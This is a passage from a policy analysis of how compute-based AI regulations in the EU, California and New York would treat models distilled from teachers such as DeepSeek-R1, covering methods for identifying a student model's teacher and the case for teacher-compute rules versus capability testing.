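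DeepSeek would probably never have to make this calculation, because its fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold for companies that modify another company's model. A third of the base model's compute is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's fine-tuning used at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.07% of the base model's compute, and would have needed about 1,400 passes through its dataset to reach the threshold. Modifiers who can't estimate the original compute use a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, which is still 13 times what DeepSeek used.

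A larger student would have the same ratio, because the ratio depends only on the number of tokens. It is 0.07% for any Qwen2.5 model trained on 18 trillion tokens and then on three passes through DeepSeek's dataset.

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The amending bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) counts the original training run as well as later changes to "a preceding foundation model", so Qwen's pretraining seems to count toward the student's total. Even so, that total falls short of the threshold by a factor of 28.

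The original distillation clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) does not cover the distilled model because its teacher, R1, is too small. R1 used 1/25 of the 10²⁶ operations that the clause requires. The clause also requires a cost of $100 million, but at $2 per GPU-hour, R1's pretraining cost about $5.3 million and the later work about $0.3 million.

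The student would probably have fallen outside the bill even with a qualifying teacher. The $5 million minimum for the student applied to the cost of its "final training run" at average American cloud prices. Fine-tuning this student costs between $2,000 and $14,000 under Epoch AI's assumptions of 15% to 35% efficiency and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The bill has no rule for a base model from another company, so a court might have decided that the final training run included Qwen's pretraining. That would cost $4 million to $20 million on the same assumptions, or about $2.5 million at the price Erben and colleagues cite.

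It also defined distillation as training a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student might fit that description in mathematics, but its smallest student probably would not, because it scores about a third as high as R1 on AIME.

Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy, which extends a teacher's legal status to its students, has no effect here because the teacher, R1, is itself below the European threshold. Their second remedy lowers that threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP for distilled models. The student exceeds this more than threefold if the count includes the base model's training compute, but without it the count is at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below the threshold. In the United States, the same remedy would set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the student is below that under either count.

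Casper and colleagues would leave out the Qwen base, which DeepSeek obtained for free, and count R1's training, which DeepSeek paid for. This is almost the reverse of the European count, but the total is similar, at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Much of that total is the pretraining of V3, which DeepSeek published in December 2024, a month before R1. It would count because Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators include a developer's own releases from the previous six months. Without that rule, DeepSeek could treat V3 as an open resource and declare only the later training, probably no more than 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

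Their count would also include discarded work, and perhaps some of the research behind R1. DeepSeek hasn't published the total compute used in its experiments, so 4 × 10²⁴ is closer to a minimum than to an estimate for the whole project. The count would pass 10²⁵ if the experiments attributed to R1 used more than 1.5 times as much compute as its training. That is possible, since Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up less than half of developers' spending on research compute.

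All the inputs in the table total 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the European threshold, so a regulator could count all of them and still miss this model.

### The other five students

Repeating the calculation for DeepSeek's other distilled models shows how much the result depends on the base model. The Qwen figures below assume 18 trillion tokens and exclude the extra mathematical pretraining that the two smallest models' bases received. Epoch AI says Llama 3 70B and its later versions took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. The 8B figure assumes that the smaller Llama trained on as much text as the 70B model.

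| Student | Pretraining the base model (FLOP) | With R1's training added |
|---|---|---|
| 70B (Llama) | About 6.5 × 10²⁴ | About 1.05 × 10²⁵ |
| 32B (Qwen) | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 14B (Qwen) | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 8B (Llama) | About 7 × 10²³ | About 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 7B (Qwen) | 8 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 1.5B (Qwen) | 1.6 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |

If a regulator counted the training compute of both the base and the teacher, the 70B student would be almost exactly at the European threshold. It would be slightly above using Epoch AI's figure for R1, and slightly below using the lower figure that DeepSeek's later disclosures suggest. A law should not depend on such a fine estimate, especially when the disputed part is the compute used for another model's reinforcement learning.

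A threshold of 10²⁴ that counts the base model's compute covers the three largest students but not the three smallest. One of the three it leaves out, the 7B model, far outscored GPT-4o in competition mathematics. Adding the compute of the teacher, R1, puts all six above the threshold, but their totals then differ by a factor of only 2.5, whereas the largest base took about 40 times as much compute as the smallest. A teacher-compute rule would therefore be little help in deciding which of the six deserves the most attention.

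### An outside group with public traces

Suppose a university group with no connection to DeepSeek or Qwen downloads the same base model and trains it on an equally large public set of R1 traces. The student could be as capable as DeepSeek's.

The European count hardly changes. The group may leave out the compute used to generate the traces, because they are public, but the base model still brings the total to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, the weights and the traces are both open resources, so the group counts only the fine-tuning. Its total is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less than DeepSeek's 4 × 10²⁴, for what could be an identical model. Their count therefore measures how much compute a developer has used, which can be very different from what its model can do.

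Real projects can be much smaller. Muennighoff and colleagues' run on 1,000 examples took about seven H100-hours, or less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is under a millionth of the European threshold. A later version of their student, s1.1-32B, was trained on R1's solutions instead of Gemini's. It scores 52.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for the Qwen model it started from, according to the model card for Multiverse4FM's *Multiverse-32B*. Multiverse-32B started from the same Qwen model and was trained partly on the same public traces, so other groups also work this way.

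### A much larger teacher

R1 is a small teacher relative to current thresholds. A hypothetical closed teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and using 500 billion parameters per token would be well above every threshold discussed so far.

If this teacher writes the same 4.31 billion tokens, running it costs

$$2 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (4.31 \times 10^{9}) \approx 4.3 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

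For a student that starts from Qwen2.5-32B, the European total remains 3.5 × 10²⁴. Training the teacher took more than 100 times as much compute as training R1, but the student's count rises by only about 0.1%. Discarded answers would bring the total to 10²⁵ only if the developer generated about 1,500 answers for each one it kept.

Larger transfers of text through an API also add little to the count. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, if Anthropic's allegations about the number of exchanges are right. The invented teacher would use 10²³ FLOP to write that many tokens, or 1% of the European threshold.

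The result changes when a student learns from the teacher throughout pretraining. Over 20 trillion tokens, running the teacher costs 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by itself. Training a new 32.5-billion-parameter student on those tokens adds 3.9 × 10²⁴. For a teacher with $N_T$ active parameters and a student with $N_S$, the threshold falls at the number of tokens $D$ for which

$$(2N_T + 6N_S)\,D = 10^{25}$$

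In this example, the limit $D$ is about 8.4 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, the limit falls to about one trillion kept tokens. With a teacher of R1's size and no discarded text, it rises to about 37 trillion. The student's size matters little here. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter student with the original teacher raises the limit only from 8.4 trillion to 9.9 trillion tokens, so a tiny model could be classified as a systemic risk under the European count because a very large one generated its training data.

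A developer could reduce this count in at least two ways. It could publish the synthetic text, which would remove the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or it could distill from a teacher that is still in training. Epoch AI notes that some Llama 4 models used the second method, called codistillation, in which a small model trains alongside a much larger one. The larger model has to process the text for its own training anyway. The European Commission includes compute that contributes to the student's capabilities but excludes compute used to train its teacher, and in codistillation the same operations do both. If the exclusion applies, the student's count falls to 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

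### Which rules catch which students

In the next table, both students of the large teacher belong to the company that trained it. The student trained on 4.3 billion tokens starts from Qwen2.5-32B, and the one trained on 20 trillion starts from scratch. Neither the proposal by Casper and colleagues nor the sum of everything has its own threshold, so the table uses 10²⁵ FLOP for both. Where a rule depends on a count, the count appears in brackets.

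| Rule | DeepSeek's 32B student | Outside group, public traces | Large teacher, 4.3 billion tokens | Large teacher, 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold, 10²⁵ | No (3.5 × 10²⁴) | No (3.5 × 10²⁴) | No (3.5 × 10²⁴) | Yes (2.4 × 10²⁵), unless the text is public |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, 10²⁶ | No (3.5 × 10²⁴) | No (3.5 × 10²⁴) | No (3.5 × 10²⁴) | No (at most 2.4 × 10²⁵) |
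| Original RAISE clause | No, teacher too small | No, teacher too small | Probably not, student too cheap | Possibly, depending on the price of compute |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, first remedy | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, second remedy in the EU, 10²⁴ | Yes (3.5 × 10²⁴) | Yes (3.5 × 10²⁴) | Yes (3.5 × 10²⁴) | Yes (at least 3.9 × 10²⁴) |
| Casper and colleagues | No (4 × 10²⁴) | No (2 × 10²¹) | Yes (5 × 10²⁶) | Yes (5 × 10²⁶) |
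| Sum of everything | No (7.5 × 10²⁴) | No (7.5 × 10²⁴) | Yes (5 × 10²⁶) | Yes (5.2 × 10²⁶) |

The third case matters most for closed frontier models. A company with a very large teacher can improve an open base model with a few billion tokens, and only rules that count the teacher's training, or a much lower threshold, will cover the improved model. If a different company does the distilling, the outcome under Casper and colleagues' principles is less certain, since the teacher's training may not count.

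The lower threshold covers all four students, but the teacher has little effect on that result. Qwen2.5-32B is already above 10²⁴ FLOP before any distillation from R1, and any use of distillation would trigger the lower threshold. Muennighoff and colleagues' student, trained on 1,000 examples, would be covered, as would DeepSeek's, trained on 800,000. Their European totals differ by less than 0.2%, while their AIME scores, before budget forcing, differ by more than 20 points.

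## Forensic evidence: whether a model's teacher can be identified

The calculations for DeepSeek's students were possible because DeepSeek had named their teacher. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold, or that trained on a rival's model without permission, has good reason not to name its teacher. A regulator applying a teacher-compute rule would then need other evidence, either access records from the company that runs the teacher or traces of the teacher in the student's outputs and weights.

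### What developers disclose

Even honest developers may not know all their models' teachers. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes ModSleuth, an AI agent that reads a model's public documents and code, lists the other models and datasets behind it, and then repeats the search for each of those. In four well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. The developers hadn't known about some of these dependencies.

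Some of these upstream models wrote training examples, while others only filtered data or graded answers. Filtering leaves little or no trace in the finished model, so disclosure may be the only way to learn of it. ModSleuth finds only what developers have declared, so a model with few listed dependencies may have others that its developer didn't disclose. A rule that relied on disclosure alone would therefore favor developers that published less.

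A model can also learn from another by accident. People post chatbots' answers, whole conversations, and articles that a model wrote or translated, and developers collect this text when they gather web pages for pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers have acknowledged that some pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not add such text on purpose.

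If models had written just 1% of V3's 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens, that would be 148 billion tokens, over 30 times as many as DeepSeek used to train its students. A model probably learns less per token from scattered model-written web text than from selected reasoning traces, but it can pick up some of the same writing habits. Nobody can reliably separate such text from human text, which is one reason the EU's count leaves out public synthetic data.

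### Access records and the 2026 allegations

A company that sells access to a closed model can see each account's requests and the model's responses. In February 2026 Anthropic used such records to accuse three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs to improve their own models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges to these companies, made through about 24,000 accounts that Anthropic calls fraudulent.

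| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly sought | Stated link to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

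Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. If the records are as described, they are good evidence that the companies' employees used Claude heavily. They are weaker evidence that the companies trained models on Claude's answers, because Anthropic can't see what happened to the answers afterward. Its strongest evidence of training concerns MiniMax, which it says moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. A company testing its rivals' products might also switch quickly, but testing probably wouldn't require 13 million exchanges.

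OpenAI made similar allegations against DeepSeek that month. Just Security traces the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After R1's release, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Google also reported attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning but did not name a company.

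In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. The table draws on The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Has used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok since late 2024 |
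| Moonshot | Used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Collected reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Collected reasoning and coding outputs in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

To apply a teacher-compute rule, a regulator would need to know which teacher trained which student, and these accounts often don't make that clear. CyberScoop lists R1 among DeepSeek's students and Grok 4 among its teachers, but Grok 4 came out about six months after R1. For Moonshot, the regulator would have to consider 18 teachers, most of which have no published compute figure.

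The agencies also say that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. According to KEYT, they infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. Those are evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but not of how much it helped. The agencies say only that the Chinese government was likely aware.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had dismissed an earlier White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

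American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lack "any actual evidence", according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also points out that Chinese models appear very soon after American ones, and says many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

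The argument about timing is weak because fine-tuning is fast. Muennighoff and colleagues' run took 26 minutes, and even a far larger one could fit between releases a few weeks apart. The ministry is right that Americans learn from Chinese models too. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, for example, used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a teacher. But DeepSeek had released that model openly, while Anthropic says the use of Claude broke its terms of service. The complaint about evidence is the strongest of the three arguments, at least against Anthropic, which has described its records but not published them.

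### How much the collected data mattered

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, cites this estimate and argues that even a third of it would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". The report uses an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's data, so a third of Lambert's estimate would be about 8 to 21 times as much.

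The companies' shares also differed greatly. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. If each company's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek's came to roughly 1.4 billion to 3.7 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, and MiniMax's to about 120 billion to 310 billion. The allegation against DeepSeek therefore involves much less data than one might assume from the headline total, although even a thousand well-chosen examples can greatly improve a student's mathematics.

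Lambert thinks a dataset the size of MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model's later training, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that distillation cuts compute severalfold.

According to CNAS, nobody outside the companies can measure the effect of distillation directly, because that would require training the same model twice, with and without the collected data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distill or because Chinese developers prioritized them. CNAS still considers the evidence sufficient for policy, partly because competitive companies would be unlikely to spend so much on something that didn't work. That inference is reasonable for distillation in general but provides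 little evidence about any particular model.

### Testing the student

Researchers have also tried to identify a teacher from the student alone. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five possible teachers. Comparing the students' wording with each teacher's was little better than guessing, but comparing sentence structure worked better. They replaced each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and trained a simple classifier on the most common sequences of four parts of speech. The classifier identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance.

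Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They ask each candidate teacher the same questions and measure how well both versions predict its answers. For candidate $k$, the score is

$$f_k = \ell_R(y_k) - \ell_S(y_k)$$

where $y_k$ is the candidate's text, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the earlier version and the student. Suppose the student's loss is 0.60 on teacher A's text and 0.50 on teacher B's. B looks like the teacher. But if the earlier version's losses were 0.90 and 0.55, training improved the student's predictions by 0.30 for A and only 0.05 for B, so A is the better candidate.

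This method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for seven public models, including DeepSeek's six students. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

In those tests, the true teacher was always on the list, which a real investigator can't guarantee. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a rule that the test names a teacher only if the top candidate leads by a clear margin. With the true teacher on the list, the test named a teacher for 13 of the 19 students. With the true teacher removed, it named no model when the researchers had set the margin using other students of that teacher, but it named a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases when they had used only students of other teachers.

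Error rates like these could mislead a regulator screening many models. Suppose 10 of 100 students learned from a teacher on the list and 90 from models not on it. At the rates above, the test would make about 7 correct accusations and 24 false ones. The result with no false accusations in 19 cases is only weak reassurance, because a test that falsely accuses 15% of the time would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

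The method also depends on access to the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, the method no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the public models. Companies with closed models often hide the full reasoning, so the method is least reliable for many of the teachers in the 2026 allegations.

The test's results for models with undisclosed teachers are suggestive at best. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1, released two months earlier, ranked first among the candidate teachers. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model ranked near the top, but the researchers had to use a much older and smaller DeepSeek model for comparison. For OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b, the leading candidates were R1 and the earlier QwQ. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, call that result highly uncertain. They suggest that o1 may have influenced all these models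 to some degree, in which case the test may be detecting that shared influence.

### Logs, later training and mixed teachers

A provider could make a more precise test by using the exact questions in its access records. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, fine-tuned 50 small models on a suspected teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured how well a suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning. If $n$ of the $M$ models trained on reference answers look at least as much like students of the teacher as the suspect does, the p-value is

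$$p = \frac{1+n}{M+1}$$

The test correctly classified every suspect model as distilled or independent. But with 50 comparison models, $p$ can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 comparison models, which would be very expensive at frontier scale. The test also assumes that the investigator knows some of the suspect's training questions and how its developer trained it. No comparison model learned from a different teacher, so the study doesn't show that the test can tell one teacher from another.

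Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training on it lowered suspect models' scores, especially when a different model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged them at the 5% level. Nobody has established whether such a student would look more like a student of the original teacher or of the paraphrasing model.

Further training after distillation is less of an obstacle to identifying the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 public models that other groups had built, mostly by reinforcement learning, from two models DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its method, SCOUT, uses only text, comparing sentence patterns and correcting for candidate teachers whose writing resembles that of every model. SCOUT traced all 12 models to R1, using either mathematics questions or ordinary conversation. On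 mathematics, Rawat and colleagues' method also traced all 12 when it had the student model from before distillation, but only three when it had to use the distilled version.

A model's teacher is harder to identify when that teacher was itself distilled from another model. Jang and colleagues warn that models connected by distillation may write too much alike for a test to separate them. An investigator might establish that a teacher belonged to R1's family but not which member it was. R1 took about 25 times as much compute to train as the base model of its smallest student, so the teacher's identity could decide whether a rule based on the teacher's training compute applied.

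When a student model has several teachers, the available tests provide only partial information about them. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examined a student trained on a later version of the LIMO data, which mixes solutions from R1 and QwQ. The two teachers' influence differed between mathematics and science questions, but the method couldn't determine how much data each had supplied.

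### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make its model's text easier to trace by adding a watermark. When several next words would work equally well, such as "overcast" or "grey" in a sentence about the weather, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice. Readers don't notice the watermark, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than expected by chance.

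A student trained on watermarked text picks up a slight preference for the token choices the watermark favors. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) named this effect radioactivity. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) detected the effect with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, given access to the student's weights. The signal was about equally strong for teachers with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, so its strength can't be used to estimate the teacher's compute.

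Later work found the same effect with newer methods. In *TextSeal* (2026), three watermarks, including Google's SynthID, passed from teacher to student. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) flagged about 80% of the texts written by students of watermarked teachers, and at most 1.4% of those written by students of unmarked teachers. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a watermark passed to the student even when the teacher only scored the student's answers, which could matter for cases like DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader.

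Watermarks can't settle the existing allegations, because Claude's text had none when Anthropic made its accusations. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a SynthID-based watermark for future models, to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated text. It will be weaker in code and factual writing, which allow fewer choices of wording, and much of the alleged collection concerned code. A complete rewrite of the text removes it, and *Radioactive Feedback* also found that its own watermark weakened under training designed to remove it. As more providers watermark their text, more watermarked text will appear on the web, so a faint watermark in a student model may come from ordinary pretraining data.

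### Standards of proof

An official usually needs only reasonable suspicion to open an inquiry. A civil case generally requires that a claim be more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Classifying a model under a teacher-compute rule would probably require something like the civil standard.

A developer's own statement that it used a particular teacher would normally meet that standard, but a denial that it used any teacher proves little unless inspectors can examine the training data. That data matters most when a company distills its own private model, because outsiders can't query that model and no other provider has logs of its use.

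Authenticated access logs could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company obtained a model's answers. If the volume and timing fit a particular release, the logs could also make it more likely than not that the company trained on those answers. Anthropic's published summary doesn't meet that standard, but it would justify an inquiry.

Attribution tests without logs or watermarks also justify only an inquiry, because their error rates depend on which candidate teachers the investigator included. A strong inherited watermark is better evidence. It can practically rule out chance and show that a provider's text was in the training data, but it can't show whether the developer put it there knowingly. Logs and a watermark together could meet the civil standard of proof, especially if the student model had clearly learned the exact answers that the provider sent to the developer's accounts.

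## Counting the teacher's compute or testing the student

Even a regulator that knows which model was a student's teacher must decide how much that should matter. Pistillo and Villalobos would regulate every student whose teacher exceeds a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for closer study, and capability tests to decide which safeguards each one needs. Three invented but realistic cases show where these approaches differ. In each, the developer wants to publish the student's weights.

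| Student | Compute behind the student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's own small model | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all the laboratory's | The laboratory's unreleased model, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| A university's student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all from an open base model | An open model that the university names, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| An unauthorized student | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all from an open base model | A rival's closed model that the developer doesn't name, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

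### The case for counting the teacher

The main argument for a teacher-compute rule is that it would cover the "incognito" teacher that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, which a company keeps private while publishing its students. The laboratory in the first case used 50 times the European threshold to train its teacher, but the model it publishes is at less than a third of that threshold. Under a teacher-compute rule, publishing the student would bring the same duties as publishing the teacher, so the company could not avoid them by keeping the teacher private.

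Few companies would train a model that large just to avoid regulation. At the price Heim and Koessler estimate, $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, the teacher would cost about $350 million. The more realistic worry is that a company that already has such a model for internal use will publish students distilled from it without testing them.

New York's amended RAISE Act partly addresses this problem. It will require large frontier developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their models' internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state should therefore learn about many private teachers, but publishing a small model distilled from one would still trigger no duty.

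A teacher-compute rule also has the advantage of applying before the student is trained, when there is nothing to test. The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice three to four weeks before training begins. These notice periods suit training runs that last months, but fine-tuning a student can take less than an hour. Under a teacher-compute rule, a regulator could set conditions for future students as soon as the teacher was finished.

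Pistillo and Villalobos also argue that equally capable models should face the same rules, whatever technique produced them. Their argument is about fine-tuning, but it applies just as well to distillation. If a good teacher cuts the compute a student needs by a factor of four, the laboratory's model could match an ordinary model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet only the ordinary model would exceed the European threshold.

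### Weak students, numerous students and small developers

Counting the teacher's compute removes that inequality but creates another, because a strong teacher can have weak students, as DeepSeek's smallest model shows. This objection is weaker if the rule creates only a rebuttable presumption. Erben and colleagues point out that under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP may try to show that it poses no systemic risk. A weak student's developer could do the same with a fairly simple test.

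New York's first RAISE bill covered a student model only if it was about as capable as its teacher. That test doesn't measure how dangerous the student is. As teachers improve, a student could be far less capable than its teacher and still be able to help with a serious attack.

The opposite error, missing a student whose teacher is capable but below the compute threshold, is harder to fix. Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold but roughly as capable as Grok 4, so a developer can avoid a teacher-compute rule by choosing an efficient teacher like it. The rule relies on the link between compute and capability, as ordinary thresholds do, but uses the teacher's compute instead of the student's.

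A popular teacher may also have thousands of students. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most were probably not distilled, but they show how many models can descend from one family. Heim and Koessler propose repeating capability tests only periodically and when a modified version amounts to a new model family. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or model families instead of individual models.

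Grouping works well for a laboratory that trains several sizes of student on the same data, because it can test the most capable students and apply the results to the rest. Grouping works less well for students of an open teacher, because unrelated developers train them from different base models and on different data.

Many of those developers are small. The university in the second case might spend a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning and much more on a thorough safety test. New York's legislators responded to this concern with exemptions. The first bill excluded accredited universities doing academic research, and BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, lists a similar exception in the bill that amended the act. An exemption makes sense for reporting duties but not for a release threshold, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever publishes it. If public funds paid for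 the test, the university would avoid the cost and its model would still be subject to the threshold.

### Dividing the teacher's compute

Under Casper and colleagues' principles, a laboratory that publishes ten students of its own teacher would count the teacher's training ten times. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students may seem fairer, but the result depends heavily on the method. The table below gives figures for the laboratory's model, where $C_S$ is the student's own compute and $C_T$ is its teacher's.

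| Method | Count | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge each student in full | $C_S + C_T$ | 5.03 × 10²⁶ |
| Divide equally among $n$ students | $C_S + C_T/n$ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ if $n$ = 72 |
| Divide by tokens | $C_S + C_T\,d/D$ | 3.002 × 10²⁴ |
| Count only the larger of the two | $\max(C_S, C_T)$ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Estimate the equivalent ordinary training | $k\,C_S$ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ if $k$ = 4 |

Equal division is easy to exploit. The laboratory's model falls below the European threshold once the teacher has 72 students, and most of those could be tiny models fine-tuned for a few dollars each. A student's status could also change long after its release if more students were trained from the same teacher.

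Division by tokens assigns the student a share of the teacher's training compute equal to the fraction of the teacher's lifetime output that the student learned from. Suppose the student learned from $d$ = 4.3 billion tokens and the teacher writes $D$ = 10¹⁵ tokens in its lifetime, mostly for customers. The student's share is then about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which hardly changes its total. This method also assumes that ability grows in proportion to the number of tokens, but in the mathematics experiments a thousand examples produced much of the gain.

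The last method counts the compute an ordinary model would have needed to perform as well as the student. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a version of this idea under the name "adjusted compute". The method is the most principled of the five, but calculating $k$ requires measuring the student's performance, and the regulator could use that measurement directly.

The best reply to the objection is that the regulator doesn't need to divide the teacher's compute among its students. Compute is used here as evidence of what a model might be able to do, and a student doesn't learn less when others learn from the same teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos's first remedy requires knowing only whether the teacher exceeds the threshold. Counting only the larger of the two models also avoids division. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend that, for models assembled from several existing ones, only the component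 with the most compute should count.

Opponents of counting a teacher's training compute argue that nobody can reliably convert it into the ability its student gains. Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law supports this argument, since it predicts that the same student will benefit very differently from different teachers. Teacher compute can therefore help a regulator decide which students to examine, but it can't measure what they learned.

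### Chains of students

Students can become teachers in turn, and the chains that ModSleuth traced had up to eight steps. If the rule covers every student of a covered model, and every student of those students, it soon reaches models whose developers have never used the original teacher. Even an ordinary base model might count as a distant student, because web pages contain many chatbot answers.

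New York's first bill covered models distilled from a frontier model that had itself crossed the compute and cost thresholds, but not models distilled from those students. A laboratory could have trained a private student, used it to teach another and published only the last model. The extra step might reduce ability only slightly. NTele-R1-32B-Math, which apparently had two teachers in succession, outscored the first, R1, on AIME.

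A limit based on the amount of data would have to be very low, because a student can learn a lot from a thousand examples. A limit based on what developers knew would apply to those who deliberately used a covered model or one they knew was descended from it. This would exclude developers who picked up model outputs accidentally in web text, but it would also give developers a reason not to ask where their data came from.

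Another option is to use a test to decide where the chain ends. A student that clearly tests below the danger level would not pass the original teacher's status on to its own students, but one that tests above it would, however many generations separated it from that teacher. This cut-off would be imperfect, because a later student can surpass its immediate teacher through further training. But it would be less arbitrary than a fixed number of generations, because it depends on the capabilities passed down the chain.

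### The case for testing the student

If the regulator tests every student's capabilities, it doesn't need to identify the teacher, estimate the teacher's compute or set a limit on generations. Testing can also catch students of efficient teachers and small models that became dangerous without a teacher.

*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only if the models developers can train below them remain safe. Capability tests check that condition directly. The researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute can replace such tests. In a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but think her criticism overlooks its value as a first filter.

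*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that require stronger security and deployment controls for models above a capability threshold. The laboratory in the first case may therefore have tests ready, but the university and the unauthorized developer probably don't.

A student can be tested before publication, which is the deadline that matters for a release threshold. The usual objection is that a test comes too late, because a developer must finish a model before anyone can test it. That is a serious problem for a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less so for a student that costs a few thousand dollars to fine-tune, because its developer loses little if it fails the test.

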